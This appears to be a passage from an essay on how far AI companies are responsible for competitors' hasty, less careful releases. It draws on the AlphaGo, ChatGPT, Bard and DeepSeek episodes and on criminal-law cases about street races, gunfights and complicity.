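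But DeepMind also had an excuse, because it knew in April 2017 that the plan was coming whether or not Ke Jie lost, so one more defeat could change little. The Chinese authorities had also helped to organise the event. This weakens the case against DeepMind, just as the case against A would be weaker if B had invited A to make the announcement and provided the hall.

There is no evidence that anyone at DeepMind or Google wanted China to speed up. Google presumably hoped the event would improve its standing in China, which had blocked its search engine for years. If anything, a stronger Chinese AI industry would have made this harder by reducing China's need for Google.

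### Whether the plan was a wrong

A government that tries to build an industry isn't normally doing anything wrong. The State Council's plan included better medical care and public services, and the Council promised laws, ethical rules and ways of assessing the safety of AI. Creemers and colleagues call this attention to regulation unusually foresighted. If the State Council did wrong merely by trying to lead in AI, so did the White House and Google. If the State Council did no wrong, DeepMind was not a provocateur in Ferzan's sense, since a provocateur risks provoking wrongdoing.

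Some parts of the plan are harder to defend. The New York Times reported that China wanted to use AI to track people on cameras, censor the internet and predict crimes. Someone who thinks these uses wrong could say that DeepMind helped to bring them about, although their link to AlphaGo is especially weak. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie did not show anyone how to find a dissident in a crowd. Chinese companies were already among the world's best at recognising faces and voices, and the police already had uses for both.

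A more serious worry is that the plan made other countries hurry. According to the article carried by CNAS, technologists in the United States saw it as a direct challenge to America's lead. If so, China's government was the first agent, and American officials and companies were the intervening agents. The plan could then have added to the danger even if every step of it was lawful and reasonable.

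DeepMind would bear only a small share of the responsibility for that danger. It could perhaps have foreseen that China would respond to AlphaGo, but not how the United States would respond to China. American officials also had plenty of their own reasons to act, including those in the three reports they had written before the plan existed.

One could object that this lets every company in a race excuse itself by pointing to how many others took part. That would be a bad excuse if AlphaGo had clearly made the race more dangerous. But nobody has shown which safety measures China or the United States would have taken if the plan had come out a year later. Until someone does, critics can say that DeepMind may have helped bring some AI research forward, but they can't point to a harm.

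### A demonstration and a reckless release

DeepMind also had a good reason to play Lee Sedol. Quartz notes that as recently as 2014, people expected computers to need another decade to reach this level. The only convincing way to prove them wrong was to beat one of the world's best players in public. DeepMind had already beaten the European champion in private, but many experts still expected Lee Sedol to win.

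Correcting that belief helped people who worried about AI as well as people who wanted to build it. A government that underestimates how fast a technology is advancing won't prepare for it, and researchers who study its dangers will struggle to get funding. But the same knowledge can make rivals hurry, as it can in the 2013 racing model. Announcing a scientific result can therefore do harm, and those who announce one should consider who will act on it.

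A reckless release is different because the product itself puts people at risk. If A releases an untested model that helps criminals attack hospitals, A is responsible for those attacks whatever B does. AlphaGo could not hurt anyone, so any case against DeepMind has to depend entirely on what other people chose to do.

The two cases also differ in what a rival must do to catch up. A competitor had to do good research to match AlphaGo, but it could work as carefully as it liked. When a company has skipped its safety tests and taken the market, the quickest way for a rival to match it is to skip them too. The racing experiment gives some support to this distinction, since players responded more clearly to a rival's unsafe move than to falling behind.

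The defence is weaker for the Wuzhen match in May. A few months earlier, a new version of AlphaGo had played sixty quick games online against top professionals, including Ke Jie, and won them all. The Wuzhen match was a better test because players had more time for each move, but few experts doubted that AlphaGo would win. The match's main value was publicity and the pleasure of seeing how the best players would cope. That was enough to justify the match because it probably made so little difference to the plan. If the State Council had still been undecided, DeepMind would have needed a better reason to hold the match in China and in front of the cameras.

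### DeepSeek's release and OpenAI's reply

Eight years later, Americans applied the same comparison to themselves. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it for free. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who invests in AI, called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

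Altman replied on X that day, calling R1 impressive and writing that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He promised that OpenAI would "pull up" (bring forward) some releases. Nobody in the Chinese government ever said anything so direct about AlphaGo.

Yet it is hard to say what OpenAI brought forward. It released the reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, he said it was about two weeks away. R1 therefore made little or no difference to o3-mini's release date.

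On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. This is a better candidate for a launch that R1 moved forward, because OpenAI had not announced a date for it. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before the launch, but it published its safety report on 25 February, more than three weeks after its highest-paying subscribers got access. If R1 moved the launch forward, outsiders may have lost the chance to read the report before the launch. But OpenAI has not said when it originally planned to launch deep research, so this is a guess.

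Altman also had a reason to promise faster releases whether or not he meant it, because investors were asking whether OpenAI had lost its lead and the promise was a good answer. As with AlphaGo, a rival's success helped people do what they already wanted to do.

DeepSeek did more to enable its rivals than DeepMind had, because it released the model itself as well as a description of how it had trained it. OpenAI already knew how to build such models, so the release mainly prompted it to act. Its response was plainly a free choice. Altman could have kept to his schedule and lost some attention for a few weeks, and he can't easily claim that a competitor he called "invigorating" left him no choice.

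## ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

Two years before DeepSeek's model prompted OpenAI to promise faster releases, OpenAI alarmed Google by releasing ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose. OpenAI released it as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. Commentators soon predicted the end of Google's search engine, because a chatbot gives one answer instead of a page of links and advertisements.

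The evidence about Google's response is better than that about DeepMind or the State Council, because employees gave reporters memos, slides and recordings. A panel of senior Google executives met to discuss the company's AI plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, according to the Deccan Herald. By 21 December, news had spread that Google's leadership had declared a "code red" (Hemmadi, 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*). Grant and Metz reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to deal with the threat. Pichai later denied issuing the code red himself but agreed that he was pushing his teams to move urgently, according to Search Engine Journal.

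Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and offered it first to "trusted testers" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). It opened Bard to some of the public on 21 March. In April it merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Bouchard, a commentator on AI, thinks this merger made Google's later comeback possible.

### Faster release and weaker safety

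A company can move faster by taking less care, but also by hiring people or dropping other projects. Critics often treat Google's haste as proof that it became less careful, but that claim needs separate evidence.

There is strong evidence that Google hurried. Google told one AI team in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023). It planned to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023. The Information later reported that managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed", which meant that legal reviews could start and finish in a day and a feature that once took a quarter took a week.

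None of this shows that Bard was less safe. Legal reviews are not safety tests, and The Information's report describes the team after Bard had launched. The team had also grown to several hundred people. A one-day review may be worse, or it may be faster only because it no longer waits weeks for someone to start it. Google also moved some of its Trust and Safety staff to help develop and release AI products, which could have made those products safer or left fewer people to check them.

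Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). In the slides that the Deccan Herald describes, Google made safety and accuracy priorities for a chatbot inside its search engine. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them.

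Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Google scores its products in several categories before releasing them. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Jen Gennai, who ran the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, told her staff that a score of 80% or 85% for "fairness" (the absence of bias) might be enough for a launch, and that they did not have to reach 99%. Child safety still required 100%.

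The most disputed decision came in March. One employee had found that Bard's suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the launch. According to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, people familiar with the process said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai answered that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She said a group of senior leaders made the final decision. Some of her colleagues thought that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

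Reviewers may object to every launch, so an objection alone doesn't show that a company has lowered its standards. But in 2020 Google had decided that a similar chatbot, Meena, was too risky to release. Digital Trends reports that Meena fell short of the company's standards for "safety and fairness". In 2023 Google heard much the same complaint about Bard and released it anyway. Google's technology and filters had presumably improved since 2020, but ChatGPT very likely contributed to the change.

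ChatGPT explains Google's lower bar for launches better than it explains the weakness of the people who were supposed to enforce it. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release. Gebru said that people who warned about harms had never had much power there. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary. Google also cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, including at least three in its responsible AI team, and Fortune (2023) notes that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon shrank similar teams in a wider round of layoffs.

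The added danger was also small compared with the disaster in the example of A and B. Bard gave wrong, biased and sometimes alarming answers, but Google released it as a limited experiment with disclaimers.

### What Google would have done anyway

According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, Pichai told a conference in October 2025 that OpenAI deserved credit for going first. Without ChatGPT, he said, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". It had not done so because the chatbot still had too many problems and Google had more reputation to lose than OpenAI did.

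He went further in April 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He called LaMDA, Google's chatbot at the time, an early version of ChatGPT, but said the version he saw was too toxic to release. Google had not yet fully trained it with human feedback, a method in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to improve it. He suggested that in some other world, Google had shipped it "nine months later or something like that".

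These remarks imply quite different effects on Bard's launch date. Bard opened to the public 16 weeks after ChatGPT. If "a few months" means about four, ChatGPT hardly changed the date. If Google would otherwise have launched nine months after ChatGPT, at the end of August 2023, then ChatGPT brought Bard forward by about five months. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, told the Washington Post that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, in which case Bard came out later than planned.

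None of these witnesses is ideal. Pichai has a reason to say that Google was close to a launch, because it makes the company look less badly beaten. Lemoine no longer worked at Google, and plans can slip. Still, it seems safe to say that ChatGPT did not make Google build a chatbot, and that it brought the launch forward by at most half a year, if at all.

However, the but-for test is misleading if we apply it only to the launch date, because ChatGPT may mainly have changed how good Bard had to be. Even if Google would have launched in March 2023 anyway, without ChatGPT it would have judged Bard by its old standards, and might have spent longer fixing it or offered it to fewer people. And if Google did lose five months, it could have used them to make its chatbot less toxic, since it knew about the problem and knew a method for reducing it. In the earlier example, A brought B's decision forward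 by a month that B might have wasted.

Without ChatGPT, another company might have provoked Google a little later. Several researchers had left Google to found chatbot companies such as Character.AI, and Anthropic had a model that it had not released. But when Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, few people cared. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe".

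If LeCun was right, ChatGPT was popular partly because it had fewer restrictions, and the quickest way for rivals to match it was to drop some of theirs. That would make ChatGPT more like a reckless release than like AlphaGo. Pichai's account supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had spent two years collecting the public's ratings of its models' answers, and according to Pichai, LaMDA was toxic partly because Google had not finished the same kind of work. Both men may be partly right, since a company can train its model well and still let it discuss subjects that a more cautious rival would avoid.

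ChatGPT also affected Google in a way that had little to do with losing customers, because it in effect tested for Google whether the public would tolerate a flawed chatbot. Pichai said he was excited when it launched because "the window had shifted", apparently meaning that people would now accept an imperfect chatbot. According to Insurance Journal, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if they called it an experiment. This effect is mostly triggering, since Google already had a chatbot and its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT depends. But it comes close to enabling, because fear of embarrassment had been one of the main things holding Google back.

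It also weakens the claim that Google had no choice. A company that was free to wait, as Google was, and that welcomed the chance to launch can't put much of the blame on pressure.

### Two companies and one response

OpenAI does not seem to have expected any of this. Elad Gil, an investor who interviewed Pichai on *Cheeky Pint*, had talked to some of the people who worked on ChatGPT and remembered "a little bit of a buried launch" around Thanksgiving. His co-host, John Collison, said the success was clearly a surprise. These are second-hand memories from more than three years later, but they fit ChatGPT's label as a "research preview" and the public's indifference to BlenderBot.

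On Blomberg's view, people are to blame for what they intended or foresaw. OpenAI would then deserve little blame for alarming Google in November 2022, however large the effect was. But OpenAI was negligent if nobody there asked how its rivals would respond to a successful product. Its own Charter had warned of a race without time for adequate precautions, so it had more reason than most companies to ask. It also couldn't claim ignorance for long, because Google's reaction was in the news by Christmas.

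Microsoft had no such excuse. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and on 7 February 2023 it unveiled a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the event that "the race starts today", according to Forbes. He told The Verge that he hoped Google would want to come out and show that it could dance, and that "I want people to know that we made them dance". Few first agents say so clearly that they intend to provoke a rival. Later that year he attributed the challenge to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

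Nadella's boast was partly false, however. Google had declared its code red seven weeks before he spoke and announced Bard the day before, so his words can't have caused either. Microsoft's plans may have contributed to the announcement, since reporters had revealed in January that it was working on a new Bing, and Forbes thought that Google had rushed to get in first. But Google was already hurrying because of OpenAI before Microsoft challenged anyone.

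OpenAI probably did more than Microsoft to bring about Google's response, but it foresaw little of it. Both companies contributed to Google's decision in March to open Bard to the public despite the reviewers' objections. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that decision when it released ChatGPT. By February, however, Microsoft knew that Google was hurrying, wanted it to respond, and added to the pressure. If either company deserves blame for Google's decision, Microsoft deserves more.

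OpenAI shares responsibility with Microsoft because Altman announced the new Bing alongside Nadella (Fortune, 2023). Altman was not responsible for Nadella's choice of words, but he knew about the code red and was helping a much larger company challenge Google in its main business. OpenAI, which had been an unwitting first agent in November, was therefore acting knowingly by February.

### What Nadella intended

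Nadella wanted Google to compete, which is different from wanting it to release something dangerous. Google dominated search and earned more than 80% of its revenue from advertising, so it had little reason to replace its links with direct answers. People normally hope competitors will force such a company to improve. Gaurav Nemade, who had managed Google's chatbot work until 2020, said he saw positive changes coming out of the code red.

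This makes Nadella very unlike Stringer, who told Omar the truth so that Omar would kill. Google responded by releasing faster and weakening its safety checks, and the doctrine of double effect treats these differently. Nadella intended the faster release, but he at most foresaw the weaker checks as a side effect, and nothing he said shows that he hoped for them.

After these remarks, Nadella could not claim to be surprised that Google hurried. It is less certain that he should have expected it to cut corners. Google had a reputation for excessive caution, and he might have assumed that it would speed up without abandoning its standards. But he could also see how his own company behaved. Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had warned in 2022 that such a chatbot could spread disinformation, and Microsoft launched one anyway. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in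 an email to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later, because the first company to launch wins in the long run and the margin may be only weeks. The email came after Nadella's remarks, so it doesn't prove what he was thinking in February, but executives who believe that a few weeks can decide who wins should expect their competitors to believe it too.

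Microsoft didn't need to announce a race to improve search, which weakens its best defence, that better search was worth the risk. Nadella could have launched the same product on the same day and said that Microsoft would delay any feature that failed its safety tests, and that he hoped Google would do the same. Users would have lost nothing. The statement might not have slowed Google down, but Microsoft would have given up very little by making it.

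### OpenAI's own "code red"

On 1 December 2025, three years and a day after ChatGPT's release, Altman told OpenAI's staff he was declaring a "code red". Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users, against 800 million *weekly* users for ChatGPT, and that OpenAI hoped to raise another $100 billion from investors. Altman moved resources to improving ChatGPT, delayed other projects, including advertising, and promised a new reasoning model for the following week.

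OpenAI was responding to a rival, but there is less evidence that its response was dangerous than that Google's was. Goldman describes no shortened tests or overruled reviewers. Delaying advertisements to improve a chatbot might even be good for its users. OpenAI must have done most of the work on its new model before Gemini 3 came out, so the one-week timeline is less hasty than it sounds.

Google, however, could foresee OpenAI's response much better than OpenAI had foreseen Google's. It knew from experience what a successful rival could do to a company, and it had seen Altman promise to bring releases forward after DeepSeek's R1. As the companies kept provoking each other, neither could still plead ignorance as OpenAI could at the beginning.

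### Whether a chain of responses divides responsibility

The chain began well before ChatGPT. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI. Confino (2024) describes this exchange as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI. OpenAI's founders had acted out of fear of Google. Each company can truthfully say that it was responding to someone else, so "who started it?" is a poor question. OpenAI was the first agent in relation to Google's code red and the intervening agent in relation to Gemini 3, so we have to ask about each response separately.

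Responsibility is not a fixed sum to be divided along a chain, so if four companies take turns to speed up, each need not bear only a quarter of it.

It is more plausible that a chain dilutes responsibility, so that the first agent is less responsible for each later response. This dilution comes from uncertainty, since Frowe's example of a line of people passing logs to a fire suggests that distance alone doesn't cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each acceleration has a 60% chance of provoking another. At the time of the first act, the chance of a fourth response is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. OpenAI's actions in November 2022 therefore make it only slightly responsible for what happened in December 2025. It is fully responsible for what it did in December 2025, but that is because it chose to do it then.

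The same uncertainty can still leave the first agent with a lot to answer for, because every response adds danger of its own. Suppose each acceleration adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a disaster and again has a 60% chance of provoking the next. Treating these small risks as if they simply add up, the first company should expect to add

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points

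Only 1 of those points comes from its own product. If the chance of a response is 90%, the total rises to 10 points. So launching the same product can be fairly safe in an industry where rivals rarely react and very dangerous in one where they almost always do.

The second company can do the same calculation from its own starting point and also get 2.5. Adding the two results would overstate the danger of the race, because most of the second company's 2.5 points are already in the first company's total. But both companies may be responsible for the same danger, just as a gunman and the man who sent him are both responsible for one death.

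The sum assumes that every response is as likely and as harmful as the last, which is probably wrong. A company already moving as fast as it can won't speed up because a rival launches another product. In 2022 Google's strict review process was holding back a working chatbot, so ChatGPT could change a great deal. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was already releasing models as often as it could manage, and Gemini 3 mostly led it to move staff from one project to another. Google had much better reason to expect a response to Gemini 3 than OpenAI had to expect one to ChatGPT, but OpenAI probably had less caution left to lose than Google had in 2022.

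## Street races and gunfights: complicity between opponents

When Nadella announced that "the race starts today", he described Microsoft and Google as participants in a single event. If he was right, each company may be responsible for more than the responses it provokes. Two people who rob a bank together are both responsible for the whole robbery, even if only one of them carries a gun. This is *complicity*, which is responsibility for another person's wrong that comes from contributing to it or taking part in it.

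But unlike bank robbers, who share a goal, competitors want each other to lose. Street races and gunfights sometimes kill people, so courts have had to decide whether opponents can share responsibility for what one of them does.

### Two street races

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided *Commonwealth v. Root* in 1961. Root had accepted a challenge from another driver, Hall, to race at night on a rural highway, and they drove at 70 to 90 miles per hour. Near a bridge, where the road narrowed to two lanes, Hall tried to pass. He crossed into the oncoming lane, hit a truck and died. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter.

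The court overturned the conviction. Root had been reckless, but the judges held that a homicide conviction requires a more direct cause than civil liability does, and nothing Root did had forced Hall to swerve. They contrasted his case with an earlier one in which a racer had cut sharply in front of another car and sent it into a tree. They also worried that under a looser test, people could be guilty of manslaughter for double parking. A Pennsylvania court had once held an employer liable in a civil case because its driver double-parked a truck and a passing car hit a child who was walking around it.

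Justice Eagen, who dissented, thought Hall had reacted as one would expect when Root was racing him and trying to stay in front. Nobody had shown that Hall saw the truck before he pulled out. Eagen also objected that, on the majority's reasoning, Root would have been innocent even if the truck driver had died. Hall had chosen to race, much as Bosque chose to inject Kennedy's heroin, but the truck driver had made no such choice. Eagen's second objection matters for AI because the people B's model kills are in the truck driver's position.

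In one Iowa case, Matthew Sulgrove was already speeding through Des Moines in April 1980 when he came up behind Michael McFadden, whom he knew. McFadden repeatedly moved across to stop him passing, and soon they were side by side at an estimated 70 to 75 miles per hour. Sulgrove lost control, crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car. The crash killed both Sulgrove and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger in the other car. McFadden's car did not hit either vehicle.

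In *State v. McFadden* (1982), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld McFadden's convictions for both deaths. It saw no need for Pennsylvania's stricter test, because prosecutors already had to prove that he was reckless and that the harm was foreseeable. McFadden argued that Sulgrove would have crashed anyway, but there was evidence that the competition had made Sulgrove drive faster and more recklessly. Similarly, B's managers might have dropped some of their tests anyway and dropped more because of A.

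The trial judge had also found McFadden guilty as Sulgrove's accomplice, but the Supreme Court relied only on what McFadden himself had caused. An accomplice shares in someone else's crime, and Sulgrove could not commit manslaughter against himself. So a racer can be responsible for his rival's crash without being his accomplice.

McFadden also claimed that he had dropped out of the race before the crash. The judges thought this could matter if Sulgrove had noticed and kept racing anyway. But the last stretch, between the crests of two hills, was only 1,126 feet long, and at 80 miles per hour the cars would have covered it in less than ten seconds. Even if McFadden had begun to slow down there, Sulgrove would have had no time to respond. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing if another careful project came close to AGI. Dropping out that late would excuse OpenAI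 from responsibility for the consequences of the race only if its rival found out and still had time to slow down.

### Two gunfights

On 17 December 1992 Patrick Daly, a school principal in Brooklyn, was looking for a child who had left school when he walked into a gunfight between Shamel Burroughs and two opponents, Jermaine Russell and Khary Bekka. A stray bullet killed him. Tests could not show who had fired it, but two juries still convicted all three men of murder, and New York's highest court upheld the convictions in *People v. Russell* (1998).

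The men argued that they could not have shared a purpose, because they were trying to kill one another. Chief Judge Kaye replied that they could still have intentionally helped one another to have the fight. She distinguished the fight from an ambush because each side had accepted the other's challenge. Burroughs had told the two friends with him to run, then walked on towards Russell and Bekka, who kept walking towards him. She compared the men to a drag racer called Moon, whose opponent hit a car and killed three people. A court had held Moon responsible too, because the race would not have happened if he had declined.

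In *R v Gnango* (2011), the UK Supreme Court took this reasoning further. In October 2007 Gnango, who was 17, took a gun to a car park in south London to look for a man who he said owed him money. A man in a red bandana, known in court as Bandana Man, started shooting at him, and Gnango fired back. A bullet from Bandana Man's gun killed Magda Pniewska, a care worker who was walking home.

A jury convicted Gnango of murdering Pniewska, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the Supreme Court restored it by six votes to one. In the leading judgment, the judges held that the jury must have found an agreement "to shoot and be shot at". By making that agreement, Gnango had helped Bandana Man try to murder Gnango himself. Under the doctrine of *transferred malice*, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murdering the person he hits, and so is anyone who helped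 him. That made Gnango an accomplice to Pniewska's murder. Two of the other judges thought it simpler to treat both gunmen as full participants in an agreed gunfight.

The difficult question is whether the two men had agreed to anything. The trial judge had described their intentions as "parallel but running in opposite directions", and thought that Gnango might have provoked more shots but had not encouraged them. Lord Clarke, who was in the majority, accepted that provoking and encouraging are different in principle. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, Lord Kerr dissented partly because he thought it at least as likely that the two men had separately decided to shoot at each other at the same moment. He added that even a man who agrees to be shot at need not intend to encourage the shooting.

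Lord Kerr's doubts are persuasive. Bandana Man opened fire, and people who shoot back at an attacker are not normally agreeing to anything. The majority also relied on the fact that luck determined which gunman hit Pniewska. That is a good reason to think the two men equally wicked, but they would have been equally wicked if they had never agreed to fight. Similarly, if A and B had both cut testing and only B's model had failed, A would be as reckless as B and merely luckier, but this wouldn't show that the two companies had acted together.

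### What later English law changed

When Gnango stood trial, English law had a broad rule about *joint enterprise*, or crimes that people commit together. If two burglars broke into a house and one killed the owner, the other was also guilty of murder, provided he had foreseen that his partner might kill and carried on anyway. Under the old rule, as *R v Jogee* describes it, he did not have to intend the killing.

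The Supreme Court abolished that rule in *Jogee* in 2016. An accomplice must now intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. Ormerod (2016), in *A Note on Secondary Liability and Joint Enterprise after Jogee*, concludes that joint enterprise is no longer a separate category of liability. According to Counsel's *Jogee how OSA works*, the judges disliked the phrase "joint enterprise" because people could take it to mean guilt by association.

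The ruling in *Gnango* survived because the majority had not relied on foresight. They had said the old rule did not fit the facts, since the gunmen had not agreed on a lesser crime that then escalated. The Court of Appeal applied *Gnango* again in *Seed* (2024). Four members of one gang had driven into a rival gang's territory for revenge, and one of them died in the shooting that followed. The court upheld the murder convictions of the other three. It held that a jury could infer an agreement to shoot and be shot at if each side knew the other was virtually certain to be armed and to fire.

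This is hard to accept, because the gang would presumably have preferred to shoot its enemies and drive home unharmed, and expecting an enemy to fire back is not the same as agreeing to it. It is also unclear why the courts still look for an agreement, since *Jogee* accepts that people can be accomplices without one.

Now that *Jogee* has changed the law, an English court would have no good reason to call A an accomplice, because A didn't mean to encourage B to cut its testing, even though it foresaw that B would. But the judges in *Jogee* were deciding when to convict people of crimes as serious as murder. A could still be responsible, as McFadden was, for the danger it recklessly caused.

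### What complicity adds

The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that the law mostly doesn't need a separate concept of complicity, because accomplices are responsible for what they cause, like everyone else. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, supports much of this view with a pair of cases like Blomberg's, in which someone has an enemy killed either by asking a friend to do it or by building a machine that does it. If both methods were equally likely to succeed, the person seems to be responsible on the same basis in both cases. If so, A is responsible for the risk it imposed by making its announcement, and calling it B's accomplice adds nothing.

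The legal scholar Sanford Kadish disagreed. Like Hart and Honoré, he thought that people can influence a free act but cannot cause it, so the law needs complicity to reach those who work through others. Anyone who accepts Blomberg's argument that Stringer's words caused Omar's shot does not need complicity for that reason. But Kadish also wrote about *reckless complicity*, in which someone helps another person commit a crime without intending to, while knowingly taking an unjustified risk of doing so. This describes A better than the usual idea of an accomplice does. However, almost any business runs some risk of helping or provoking a wrongdoer, so we still have to ask whether the risk was unjustified, which is the fifth question and doesn't require the idea of complicity.

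Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, agrees with Moore that accomplices make a causal contribution, but thinks it differs in kind from the gunman's. The gunman contributes to the death directly, while the accomplice contributes to it by contributing to the gunman's wrong. Gardner also denies that the accomplice's help has to be necessary, so B's other reasons for hurrying would not clear A.

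According to Gardner, a person can sometimes commit two wrongs at once, one of his own and one as an accomplice. This could explain why we might blame A for helping to make B's managers reckless, as well as for endangering the public. But contributing cannot be enough, since the café whose coffee kept B's engineers awake contributed too. A's knowledge and intentions must also matter.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz drops the requirement of a contribution. To illustrate the problem Kutz was trying to solve, Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who asks other criminals for money to hire an assassin. Hundreds of them donate, and the villain collects far more than he needs. No single donation makes a difference, and some of the money may never be spent, yet each donor seems responsible for the murder. Kutz argues that they are responsible because each intended to take part in it.

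Suppose ten laboratories hurry and one causes a disaster. Under Kutz's theory, if all ten intended to take part in a common act, each would be responsible, even if its own launches had no effect on the laboratory that caused the disaster. But A intended to build and sell its own model. Unlike the donors, who thought of the assassination as part of something they were also doing, A did not think of B's shortened tests that way. So under Kutz's theory, A is not complicit unless the race itself is something the companies do together.

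Bazargan-Forward offers a different solution. We can be responsible for what people do on our behalf because we have authorised them to do it, and the degree of responsibility depends on how strong the arrangement is and how much is at stake. A and B do not act on each other's behalf, but B may act on behalf of its investors. If they gave B money on the understanding that it would beat A to market whatever the tests showed, they could share responsibility for the disaster even if B would have hurried without their money.

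Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on factors including how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the contributor acted, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. B's wrong was very bad, and A acted freely and knew what B would probably do. But A only gave B a motive, and did not share B's purpose at all. These factors are a sensible way to compare A with someone who had also given B its training method, or with Microsoft, which wanted Google to respond. But they measure each company's contribution to somebody else's wrong, so they don't settle whether the race was a single wrong that the companies committed together.

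One person can also be another's accomplice without the two acting together. In another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a woman with a grudge against a bank sees robbers inside it and distracts a passing police car so that they can get away with the money. The law treats her as an accomplice, though the robbers never learn that she helped. If A secretly persuaded a government to drop a testing rule because it hoped B would then release something broken, A would be complicit in B's reckless release in much the same way, whether or not they were racing.

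### Whether a race is a joint activity

People who want opposite results may or may not be acting together. Two chess players each want to win, but they are playing a game together. Each relies on the other to take turns and obey the rules, and neither could play alone. Two strangers running for the last taxi in a street also want to win, and may watch each other just as closely, but they aren't doing anything together.

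Duellists and street racers need their opponents to take part. A duel can't go ahead if one duellist goes home, and a street racer whose rival turns off is still speeding but no longer racing. But if laboratory B closed tomorrow, laboratory A would keep building its model and would probably welcome the closure. In this respect, the laboratories are more like the people running for the taxi.

A and B can produce haste between them without acting together. A laboratory with no competitors would have little reason to rush, so the haste, unlike the work, seems to depend on both companies. In English law, a person commits affray by using or threatening violence in a way that would make a bystander fear for his safety. When two people fight, the court considers the combined effect of their conduct, but as the leading judges in *Gnango* explained, the fighters need no common purpose to be guilty.

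In a race between laboratories A and B, the danger of A's haste usually seems to depend on how B will react to it, so we have to consider their conduct together. It doesn't follow that A took part in everything B did.

A is responsible for the added danger whether or not the race is a joint activity, because its announcement affected B's decision and A could foresee this. The distinction matters much more for a fifth or sixth laboratory, whose launches B's managers never noticed. If the race is a joint activity, that laboratory shares responsibility for B's disaster even if it made no difference. If the race is a set of separate acts, the laboratory is responsible only for its own haste and for whatever that haste led others to do. The second description is usually more accurate. "Race" is a convenient description of how companies across the industry behave, but it doesn't make each company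 a partner of all the others.

Even if laboratories had agreed to compete, the agreement would make A complicit in B's shortened testing only if it were an agreement to compete dangerously. The gunmen in Brooklyn agreed to use violence, and street racers agree to drive dangerously fast. Lord Brown limited his reasoning in *Gnango* to fights whose purpose is to kill or seriously injure someone. Two laboratories could agree to compete as hard as they liked and still run every test.

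### What would show a tacit agreement

Companies could make such an agreement without ever meeting. The trial judge in *Gnango* told the jury that people can agree with a nod or a knowing look, or when one takes the first step and the other joins in. The following would be evidence that A and B had tacitly agreed to race dangerously:

- **A challenge that the other side takes up.** A would have to dare B to take some particular risk, and B would have to respond to the dare. Nadella's remarks about making Google dance don't qualify, because he was challenging Google to compete in search, not to skip its tests.
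- **Refusing an easy way out.** Burroughs could have left with his friends. Similarly, B might offer to keep to six months of testing if A did the same, and A might refuse because it expected to win a faster race.
- **Matching permissions.** Both companies might publish policies that allow each to drop a safeguard if the other does. Each would then have decided in advance to take a risk on a condition that the other controls. Such a policy could also be a warning, meant to stop the other from going first. English courts have a similar problem with people who intend a crime only if something else happens, and *Speculative Leap in Inferring Conditional Intent* describes how hard it is to tell that state of mind from mere foresight.
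- **Working together to keep out a referee.** If A and B jointly lobby against a law that would make both of them test for six months, neither can easily say that it cut its tests only because of the other.

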